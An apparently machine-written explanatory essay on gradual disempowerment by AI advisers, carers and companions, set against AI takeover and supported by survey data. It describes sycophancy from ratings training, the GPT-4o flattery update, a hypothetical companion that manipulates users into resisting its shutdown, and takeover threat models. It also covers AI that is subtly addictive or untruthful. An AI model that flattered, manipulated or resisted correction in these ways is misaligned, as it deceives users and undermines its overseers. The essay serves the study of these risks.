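# Gradual disempowerment through AI advisers, carers and companions

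## What gradual disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over society as AI systems take over functions that people perform, without anyone deliberately seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and published a shorter version, *Position* (July 2025), at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In October 2026, CBS News ran a story about the idea headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

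The paper deals mostly with economies, cultures and states, but it also lists companionship among the functions in which machines could outcompete people. The process is easiest to picture in one person's life.

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in her forties starts using an assistant (a general-purpose chatbot) at work. In the first year it helps her word an awkward email to her manager, the kind of thing she used to ring a friend about. In the second she asks it about a run of headaches, gets a clear, unhurried answer, and puts off seeing her doctor, whose appointments last ten minutes. By the fifth year she is typing to it late at night about whether to stay in her marriage. At first she does this because her sister is asleep, but after a while she stops asking her sister at all. Nobody pushed her into any of this, and if asked, she would say she chose well every time.

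She may have lost nothing. If the answers are good, she may be healthier and better informed than before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, treats deference (letting another's judgement settle a question) as harmful only when it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements and actions that are not really their own.

The other people in the story have more clearly lost influence, meaning the ability to change what happens. The sister used to be able to affect the marriage by arguing, offering the spare room or refusing to hear another word about the husband. Now she only hears the outcome. The friend and the doctor have less say too. The woman has also lost some influence herself, because the friend who took her calls used to call her as well. None of them decided that this should happen.

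### The six claims

Whether a great many such circles add up to a society that has lost its grip is a separate question, and a much harder one. Kulveit and colleagues approach it from the other end, with large institutions. Their argument has six steps:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that respond to what people do and that on the whole produce what people want. Nothing guarantees this.
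2. Two things keep it so: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the plain fact that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both supports weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
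5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads. Economic power buys policy, and policy brings in more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes in any way that matters. The authors expect that this could be permanent and count it as an existential catastrophe.

They call the fit between systems and people alignment, a word AI researchers more often use for how far a single machine does what people want. Both uses depend on which people are meant. A slave economy was less aligned with slaves than with slaveholders, and the first claim averages over many such differences. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, concedes in a footnote to its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that societal systems have produced wars and pollution. It defends the claim on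 the grounds that, over the long run, populations have grown, become richer and lived longer.

None of the six steps requires an AI to disobey its owner or want power, which separates the hypothesis from the better-known fear of an AI takeover. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used clickbait to illustrate the fourth claim when speaking to 80,000 Hours. Viewers half regret watching it. Producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. Even if every producer had a perfectly obedient AI, the market would still reward clickbait.

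The word "gradual" can also mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that it is relative to scenarios in which control vanishes almost at once, and that the whole process might take only a few years. The woman in the invented case redirected most of her confidences within five years.

### Voting, buying and being needed

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which has two supports. The first, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit, is that people vote a government out or stop buying a product. The second, implicit support is that institutions cannot work without people, so they serve them even when nobody is paying attention.

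In the economy, the implicit support is wages. A bakery is under explicit pressure to sell good bread, because bad bread loses customers. It also has to pay its bakers enough to live on and keep them well enough to work, even if no customer cared. Duvenaud said in the 80,000 Hours interview that nearly everyone has labour to sell for most of their life, so a person who loses all their money can start again. If people can no longer sell their labour, they have only their savings, and someone who loses those has no obvious way to recover.

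States depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has reason to keep them educated, productive and reasonably content, and to give them some say in how they are governed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state drawing most of its revenue from AI profits would have little incentive to do so. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed"; even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and its army. He said he would worry less about a government of machines that still needed people than about a government of people that did not.

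The evidence for this is mostly historical and indirect. Duvenaud credits the decent treatment of Western citizens over the past two or three hundred years mainly to their usefulness for growth, but a sceptic could credit votes, courts and unions instead. Mass suffrage and mass industrial employment spread over much the same period in many countries, so it is hard to separate the two explanations using the historical record. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent.

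The same two supports exist in private life, where the social roles that matter here are advising, caring and keeping company. The explicit support is that people can tell a friend the advice was useless, or change doctors. The implicit one is that people need each other. A friend who will want a lift to the hospital next spring has a reason to be patient on the phone tonight, and a sister whose opinion counts has a reason to keep up with what is going on. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, an article for The Guardian Weekly, Duvenaud (2025) lists friendship among the roles for which AI developers are on track to build better replacements.

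The parallel between the economic and social cases is imperfect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the change, because those who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who do not, and they extend this to social interactions. This is plausible for companies. A hospital that insists on human surgeons after machines have become safer will look reckless, then lose its patients. But someone who keeps ringing a sister faces no such competitive pressure to stop. If people give up human advice and company, it will mostly be because they like the alternative better or find it easier, so the social version of the argument depends on people's preferences in a way the economic version does not. It could still happen without much liking for the alternative, if enough friends become unavailable because they too are talking to AI.

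### Prospering without a say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people prosper, perhaps more than ever, but have less and less influence over what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues also describe everyday life among AI coworkers, advisers, partners and therapists, in which no one need be poor or even unhappy.

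Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours how the first condition might turn into the second. Goods and services get much cheaper, and for a long while people live in what he called luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually the growth runs into some limit, perhaps land or energy. An acre that keeps a hundred people comfortable becomes very expensive because it could instead run an enormous number of digital minds, and the people living there have neither the earnings nor the political power to keep it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a negligible share of the resources in space, so the machines would give up almost nothing by setting it aside for humans. Duvenaud answered that humans would need someone to make that bargain with. He said a unified government can fence off a forest for the monkeys, but if the city spreads plot by plot, whoever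 lives at the edge of the forest will want the last piece.

He also conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for this stage. It is the most speculative part of the argument, and opinions on the odds differ accordingly. In Wiblin's summary of their interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. 80,000 Hours says in its own profile that it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

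Relative disempowerment is the kind relevant to advice, care and company from AI. The idea makes sense only if influence and welfare are separate things, which are easy to confuse because they usually rise together. Duvenaud gave the example of the English kings, who once owned nearly everything and held almost absolute power, but whose successors became figureheads with little freedom to act. The successors were nonetheless better off on most measures of welfare. A British monarch today has a warmer home and better medical care than Henry VIII had, and is more likely to live to eighty, but cannot in practice refuse a bill that Parliament has passed.

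Even solid evidence that people are satisfied with their AI advisers is evidence about their welfare. It doesn't show whether they, or the people around them, can still change what happens.

80,000 Hours allows that a society run well by benevolent AI systems, and full of flourishing people, might look like a utopia, and some people would accept losing their influence in exchange. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin added that if AI systems turn out to have welfare of their own, and most humans mean to ignore it, someone who cares about welfare as such might want humans to lose control. Duvenaud did not rule out a good future without human control, but he thought it would be a coincidence. If people keep their influence, they can still hand it over later, or choose the same future the AI systems would have brought about, instead of having to hope for a good one. This argument defends influence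 as insurance, so it does not assume that running one's own life matters even when somebody else would run it better, though it will not satisfy people who believe that.

### Ratings and sycophancy

If people are going to hand over influence to an AI adviser, it matters how the adviser was trained. Developers start with a base model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. They then train it on good answers that people have written. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted this step on his blog when OpenAI described its procedure in 2025. Next, people compare answers or mark them good or bad, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

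A rating records how an answer struck someone at the time. If the woman with the difficult marriage asks whether she is being unreasonable, an answer that takes her side may well get a thumbs-up that night, but the rating can't reflect how things stood three years later. If raters favour agreeable answers even slightly, training on millions of ratings will pick up that preference and strengthen it. The result, even if no one at the company wants it, is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

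One example is the update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the company's primary reward signal, according to the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

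Before release, some of the company's testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users rated it well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their responses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that those ratings persuaded OpenAI to launch. One short-lived faulty update is little evidence of how sycophantic other assistants are, but it does show that relying on users' approval can make a widely used product worse while every metric the company is watching looks fine. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than it had seen even a year earlier, in a passage reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

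### Forerunners

The general form of that failure is older than ChatGPT. In March 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, an essay arguing that catastrophe would probably not begin with a powerful machine surprising its makers. Trial and error on a huge scale is very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, Christiano wrote, and much worse at the goals behind them: it can persuade someone more readily than it can help them find out what is true, and raise their reported satisfaction more readily than improve their life. As more of society runs on such optimisation, human reasoning counts for less, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". One detail comes close to the present subject: investors who try to do some good with their money end up among advisers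 who manipulate them into believing that they have. (The essay's second half, about systems that seek influence for themselves, belongs with takeover.)

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a different worry, that people will grow feebler as machines take over the running of civilisation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined humanity as "a race of lotus eaters" and traced the picture to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Kulveit and colleagues focus instead on what institutions do once they no longer need people, and their argument would hold even if people stayed as sharp as ever. But Russell also made a point about helpfulness that is especially relevant to advisers. Well-designed machines might agree that people ought to exert themselves, and offer to stand back. Exertion is tiring, though, and Russell feared that people would then build machines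 a little more helpful than the machines themselves would have chosen to be.

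## How gradual disempowerment differs from an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems seek power against human wishes and obtain it. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out the usual reasoning. Developers may build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Money, computing power and political influence help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues one has a reason to acquire them. Ensuring that its goals include respect for human wellbeing is an unsolved technical problem. Such systems might succeed in gaining power if they become numerous and capable enough, and if people have already given them parts of the economy and the armed forces to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a shorter version, in which AI systems may prefer a world that they control and so choose to disempower the people trying to control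 them.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts parts of this argument and guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if that guess is right.

| | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | AI systems aim at power | Nobody aims at the outcome |
| Speed | Often sudden, but could take years | Years or decades |
| Does the AI disobey? | Yes | It need not |
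| Visible event | Usually, such as a shutdown that fails | None necessary |
| Who holds power afterwards | The AI systems | Disputed: institutions that run on AI, a few owners, or nobody in particular |

Intent and disobedience best distinguish an AI takeover from gradual disempowerment. Speed is a poor guide, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists it separately from who is responsible. Loss of control is active when an AI undermines human control and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and either kind could be quick or slow. An AI that spent ten years quietly making itself harder to switch off would still be carrying out a takeover.

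Gradual disempowerment would not necessarily stay quiet either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear: small disruptions weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects trouble much earlier, and argues that gradual scenarios leave out any real opposition and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. On this view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrived. This is a fair criticism of the economic scenario, in which millions of people would know they had lost their jobs, but it has less force where the loss is harder to notice, such as phone calls that nobody makes.

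The two dangers also call for different precautions. According to earlier work summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), abilities such as deception, programming and long-term planning could help a misaligned AI evade human control. Developers can test for those abilities and hold back a model that has them. But an AI companion, used for friendship or intimacy, could take a sister's place merely by being patient and available at two in the morning. Developers could not withhold those qualities without withholding what customers are paying for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly argues that when AI replaces workers, the capability that makes it attractive is also the hazard, so most of the precautions have to come later, in how society uses it.

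### What people lose

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and so can make them do things they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. In these terms, people who prosper without a say in those decisions are disenfranchised but largely not incapacitated.

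AI can gain power without people losing it. Someone who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients who survive can do more too. Bales uses this example to show that AI's growing abilities do not by themselves imply human disempowerment, which requires some further mechanism. In a takeover, that mechanism might be force, theft or manipulation, while in gradual disempowerment it is mostly that people and institutions have less and less reason to turn to other people.

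Human usefulness has nearly opposite effects in the two scenarios. Bales argues that an AI has most reason to control people while it can still profit from their labour or be threatened by their interference. A far more capable AI might have neither reason and leave people alone, so AIs may only have reason to dominate people within a middle range of ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger grows as people become less useful. These claims are compatible because usefulness protects people best when they are free to withhold their help. Slaveholders had reason to feed their slaves because they needed their labour, but that need also gave them reason to keep their slaves in chains.

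Bales mentions, but does not explore, the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them trying to. AI might also steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. Bales does not count that as disenfranchisement, because humans would still be making the decisions, but thinks it raises similar issues. This indirect influence may be the main issue with AI advisers.

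### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a company discovers that people keep their subscriptions longer when its AI companion says it has missed them, and tunes the companion to say so more often. This is not a takeover, because the AI is doing what its developer wants, which is to bring in revenue. It contributes to gradual disempowerment if the attachment draws enough people away from their friends and relatives, who lose influence over them while the company gains some. Bales borrows a comparison from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but does it with their consent and for their benefit, so the players are not disempowered. A company that cultivates loneliness to sell subscriptions could hardly defend itself that way. If it went on to use its customers' affection to swing an election, that would be a power grab by people.

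Suppose a companion manipulates its users to avoid being switched off. It tells them the company is about to kill it, and they flood the company with complaints. This belongs with takeover, even if it happens slowly and the users are fond of the companion. Preventing shutdown is one of the two main reasons Bales gives for an AI to seek power over people, and he allows that an AI might use social manipulation instead of force. To keep its own position, the companion has acted against its developer's wishes. One companion doing this is not a takeover, but people who worry about takeover have in mind the same behaviour in more capable and better-placed systems.

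The two companions might send identical messages, so an outsider often could not tell them apart from a single transcript. A program that has learned from user ratings that sad goodbyes prolong conversations may beg a user to stay without having any aim beyond the conversation. The difference would show when the company told the companion to stop. One that only maximises attachment would comply once retrained, whereas one that was trying to survive might look for another way to do so.

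A society whose members freely choose to consult an AI assistant, because it is better than their friends at most things, is harder to classify. The assistant is honest, obeys its users and does not flatter them. This is not a takeover, because no AI has seized anything. It fits the definition of gradual disempowerment if people end up with little ability to affect one another or their society, since people can give influence away by free choice. But "disempowerment" suggests harm, and people who knowingly handed over a task and can take it back may not have been harmed.

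*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment. Humans must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and, permanently, any realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, the population with the good assistant is only delegating, so long as it keeps the skills, friendships and institutions it would need to change its mind. People might not notice in time that they were losing these. If years of conversation with the assistant produced the preference, the case is also closer to Bales's indirect steering, and it becomes hard to say how free the choice was.

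### Whether it is a separate risk

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might help small groups of people seize power, thinks gradual disempowerment is mainly a useful way of looking at two other dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among humans. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he sets three conditions for treating it as an important risk in its own right. The scenario must not depend crucially on misaligned AI. It must end with all humans disempowered, rather than a few in charge. And it must be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a human coup aided by AI. He says he has not heard a version that meets all three.

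Davidson grants that people may stop earning wages, but argues that somebody will still own the factories and data centres, and that the owners will be human unless AI systems are allowed to own them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running the machines, because making more of them is quick and cheap. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. People who own capital can have a capable AI invest it for them, so they need not fall behind. Only a small fraction of humanity owns much, so Davidson expects wealth to become severely concentrated, but some humans would still hold it. He makes a similar argument about culture, where people with money would decide what sells.

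Davidson takes a similar view of the state. He accepts that once a government no longer needs its citizens' work, power could end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners, but he can't see how those people would lose it too. Only a few dozen of them may matter, in a few countries and companies. If engineers have solved alignment, these leaders can have truthful AI assistants, far cleverer than any human adviser, to warn them that they are about to lose power. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them negotiate. Davidson thinks everybody could still lose power in such a world, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

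*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents much the same pair of dangers as a dilemma. A misaligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity might do so. A fully aligned one would carry out human goals, but the people who controlled it could use it to take over instead, whatever their goals were.

Davidson has three further doubts. First, handing decisions to AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing help from an aligned system that would do better could be a grave mistake. Second, a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and society will understand it better once it has begun. Third, gradual disempowerment seems to require AI that is somewhat but not badly misaligned, and that condition may not last, because millions of fast AI researchers could be working on alignment. They might soon solve the problem if they were reasonably well aligned to start with,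 but if they were badly misaligned they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an AI takeover.

The factor of ten is a guess and is little help in estimating the absolute size of the risk, because the dangers being compared with gradual disempowerment are uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that nobody could be extremely confident that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk, or that it posed none. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as takeover. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

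Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In one version, about twenty companies build leading AI models and hundreds more adapt them into products. Sellers offer AI that is subtly addictive and flatters users so that they use it more. They invest less in truthfulness because customers care about it less, and some stop selling truthful AI on topics where the truth makes them look bad. Eventually, even a company's own staff may have no honest assistant to consult. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, even assuming the technical problem of alignment is solved. He still thought it unlikely to go very far, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, that truthfulness might well spread to other subjects, and staff would have good reasons to want the truth.

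This is the closest his notes come to discussing AI friends and advisers. It describes a market failure in which companies able to build an honest adviser could keep selling a flattering one, without any takeover or conspiracy. Whether to call that misalignment depends on whose wishes count.

### Aligned to whom

Kulveit's comment replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* centres on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after long and well-informed reflection, he agrees that the convincing versions of his argument rely on misalignment or on concentrated power. But people commonly use the word in a weaker sense, to mean that the AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with AI that is aligned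 in this weaker sense.

Kulveit expects the AI systems in a government or a large company to serve the institution, whose interests can differ from those of everyone in it. He rejects the idea that dozens of people control a state. The person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant, and keeps the job by doing what it rewards. A hospital AI that faithfully pursued the hospital's targets might send patients home too early, even if every nurse and manager privately preferred that it didn't.

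Kulveit applied this to the American government. If its AI systems serve the state in general, officials may approve decisions that they have no real power to change. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit would expect citizens and the rest of the state to resist. A claim that a government's AI is aligned therefore needs to specify whom or what it serves.

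For the same reason, he doubts that formal ownership will protect people. Property rights and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on capital or benefits depend on the state even more than people who can also sell their work. Like Duvenaud, he gives the example of the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer controls the money.

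A commenter in the same discussion thought British kings were a poor example of rulers quietly losing power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind, which looks more like takeover. The commenter allowed that persuasion may also have played a part, since most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to agree that ordinary people should have more say. The history seems to include both takeover and a quieter loss of power, and threats probably made the arguments more persuasive.

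Davidson was not satisfied, and asked why officials would not notice that a government's AI was becoming aligned with the state rather than with them, and adjust its goals. He also asked why an AI that did serve the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's distinction shows that an AI can be obedient without serving everyone it affects, but it does not by itself resolve Davidson's doubt that the people in charge would let themselves lose power.

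### A faithful representative for everyone

One way to settle whom AI serves would be to give every person an AI that faithfully represents them. One of Kulveit's co-authors argued in an online discussion that even this might not be enough, because some problems persist even when everyone is well advised. In a collective action problem, each party does what is sensible for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

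The co-author's example was an arms race in which every country has its own AI diplomat. Brilliant diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also compete to make binding threats first, and the less capable ones might refuse a complicated agreement for fear of losing their independence later. The co-author was unsure which would happen and said it would depend on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

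There is no good evidence yet on how much better advice would help people cooperate. It should help when they haven't noticed a possible deal or can't trust each other to keep it. It helps much less when they understand the situation but want different things. Climate change is a mixed example, because governments have had detailed scientific advice for decades and have acted on it, but less than it called for. An AI representative could also withhold bad news from a client who preferred not to hear it. One participant in the debate argued that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack.

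A sceptic in another exchange gave three conditions under which complete human disempowerment looked unlikely:

- AI systems are honest enough that their makers can prevent serious lies and tampering with measurements, including by later AI systems.
- Highly productive AI systems do not receive strong rights, above all the right to own property, before people are fairly sure that they share human values.
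- No war breaks out that seems worth fighting even at the risk of destroying humanity.

If those conditions hold, owners will know what their AI systems are doing and can change them, and politicians can correct policies that have plainly bad results. The sceptic did not assume they would hold, and put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%.

Another co-author agreed that preventing serious lies was probably feasible but did not think it would be enough. Companies can do much of their harm without outright lies, by optimising ruthlessly for profit or selecting true but misleading facts. A chief executive who learns that the company is doing damage may be unable to stop it if every competitor is doing the same. The co-author also distinguished legal rights from practical control. Even if AI systems own nothing, people may let them make most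 decisions because checking them is slow.

### When the AI is a friend or an adviser

These arguments are mostly about workers, owners and officials. Davidson's economic point does not carry over to friendship. A worker who loses a wage can live on dividends, given enough shares, but the sister in the invented case has no equivalent substitute for being consulted about the marriage. When the woman stops asking her, some of the sister's influence may pass to the company that trains the assistant, and some may disappear. Concentration of power among humans is therefore not the only alternative to misaligned AI. Davidson could reasonably answer that a family's lost influence matters far less than control of a state, and it is still unclear whether many such losses add up to a loss for society.

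His point about leaders also changes when applied to friendships. Heads of government have strong motives to keep their power and staff to warn them if they are losing it, whereas nobody has the job of guarding a friendship. But repairing a friendship is far easier than ending an arms race, since it may take only two people and a phone call. Coordination becomes a serious problem when a whole circle of friends has drifted away, because one call won't bring them all back.

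Davidson's case for truthful AI is strongest when applied to advice. An honest assistant could point out that the woman has been discussing her marriage with it for months and has not mentioned her sister since the spring. A friend might be too embarrassed to say so. But companies would have to want their product to send customers elsewhere, and Davidson himself explains, in his account of flattering AI, why they might not. His prediction about concentration also fits advice better than friendship. If a handful of companies advise hundreds of millions of people, some of the influence once spread among relatives, doctors and friends passes to those companies, whether or not they intend to use it.

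In support of Kulveit's side, the question of whom the AI serves is more personal here. The developer wants a subscriber, the user wants comfort tonight, and the same user might wish three years later that the answer had been blunter. An assistant can satisfy one of these wishes and fail the others. Even one that served its user's long-term interests perfectly would have no obligation to the sister, who isn't its user. Aligned AI could therefore protect a person's influence over their own life quite well and still leave the people around them with less. However, Kulveit's account of institutions applies less well here, because friendships have no targets to meet and seldom compete to survive.

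Of the sceptic's three conditions, the one about rights depends most on companions. People who love an AI may want it to have legal protection, and perhaps money of its own. The sceptic thought the case against strong AI rights would normally win, but that relationships with AI were perhaps the most worrying exception if progress was slow. The co-author who replied expected this condition to fail first. Davidson also saw no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital, but accepted that they might come to own it as people began to empathise with them. If that happened, affection for AI could undermine his reply about the economy, which depends on the owners being human.

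## Why people turn to AI for advice and company

The polling company Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study of friendship published in November 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These figures can include very light use, such as asking for advice on which laptop to buy or chatting to an AI companion for one evening out of curiosity. How often young people used AI also varied by country. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used it every day, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain, where nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

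The share of American adults who use AI companions depends heavily on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts "AI companion users" at 27% of adults who use the internet. The group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common was entertainment, at 66% of the group, while 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Of all internet-using adults, then, about 10% had asked for personal advice and about 5% had gone to a chatbot because they were lonely.

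Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults that February, gives similar figures even though Pew asked different questions. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support and 4%, as The Next Web (2026) reported, for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives the answers by age:

| Ever use chatbots for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
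|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Older people presumably have more medical questions than young people, yet fewer of them ask a chatbot, so familiarity with the technology probably explains part of the pattern. But the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is tenfold for emotional support and only about two and a half times for medical advice. One survey can't show whether people now in their twenties will still use chatbots this way at fifty.

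Using AI for advice or company rarely requires a product built for friendship. In the Elon survey, 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Some people start using an assistant for other reasons and gradually move on to personal subjects. Newsday describes a 74-year-old retired psychologist who had long been sceptical of AI. One night she heard an owl and asked a chatbot whether the birds might be mating, and the answer astonished her. She now discusses art and literature with chatbots and uses AI to record her dreams and sometimes to help analyse them.

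### Counting messages and counting people

People often cite a much smaller figure when arguing about how common this is. It comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used software to sort about a million messages by topic, without any person reading them. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play.

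These are shares of messages, and we can infer little from them about shares of people. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages in a month, which is close to the ChatGPT average in mid-2025. Messages about a relationship would make up 1.9% of the total (190 out of 10,000) if 19 people sent ten each, if 95 people sent two each, or if two very unhappy people sent 95 each and the other 98 never mentioned the subject.

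In June 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, so even a 1.9% share is roughly 50 million messages a day. The category is also narrow, because Chatterji and colleagues put how-to advice on all sorts of subjects under "practical guidance", the most common category. They also left out users who gave their age as under 18.

The share of messages is still the right measure of what people mostly do with an assistant, which is to get practical help, look things up and write. An earlier estimate ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but it relied on material such as Reddit and Quora posts, which Chatterji and colleagues think were unrepresentative. People are probably less likely to post about routine uses, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

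Personal use seems to be growing. According to OpenAI figures in Newsday, "self-expression" more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9% of ChatGPT messages. That category includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, so the 9% is not comparable with the earlier 1.9%.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, came closer to counting people by sampling a million conversations from March and April 2026 and keeping only one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, the user asked what they should do in their own life. Most of those questions were about health or careers, and about 12% were about relationships. The share of users who ever ask such questions must be higher, because the sample missed those who asked in a different conversation.

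### What attracts people

The simplest reason people ask chatbots for advice is that the advice seems good. In the Elon survey, 71% of companion users said it was. People also mention several other attractions, but no one has worked out how much each contributes, and people do not always judge their own motives reliably.

One reason people turn to AI is that they don't have to wait for it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, cites earlier research in which round-the-clock access made chatbots feel like a safe place to confide. Kulveit and colleagues explain that human advisers will struggle to match this because they take years to train and get tired, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it continuously.

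Cost must matter too, since ChatGPT has a free plan and a therapist charges by the hour. But users don't seem to choose chatbots just because they can't afford anything better. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, 44% of those with incomes above $100,000 used chatbots daily, compared with 28% of those below $50,000. This is weak evidence, because daily use includes use for work.

Some users praise AI for its patience. One wrote that it is "endlessly patient and always polite", and is what people would be if they were happier and less flawed. A sister who is hearing about the same husband for the ninth time may sigh. That is unpleasant, but the speaker also learns from it how often they have brought him up.

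Privacy also draws people to AI. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. One described faking a smile so as not to worry friends and family, but telling the chatbot how bad the depression really was. Yet only 31% had much trust that these conversations were confidential. They have reason to doubt it. According to Newsday, AI companies often keep conversations to train new models, and police have started to request chat logs. People seem to want privacy mainly from those who know them.

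Users also owe a chatbot nothing. Pang and colleagues describe an asymmetrical relationship in which the AI supports the user and needs no support in return, which removes both the effort of human relationships and the fear of rejection. This may be the most important attraction for the argument about influence, because friendships depend partly on people needing each other. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that giving to others is "a very important element in real relationships".

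Memory of past conversations saves people from explaining their situation again. In the romances that Pang and colleagues discuss, it also gives people enough continuity to consider themselves committed or even married, and some grieve when an update erases the AI's memory. A chatbot that knows someone's history is harder to leave, but this effect can't be very strong yet for most people, since 47% of the Elon group regularly used two or more chatbots.

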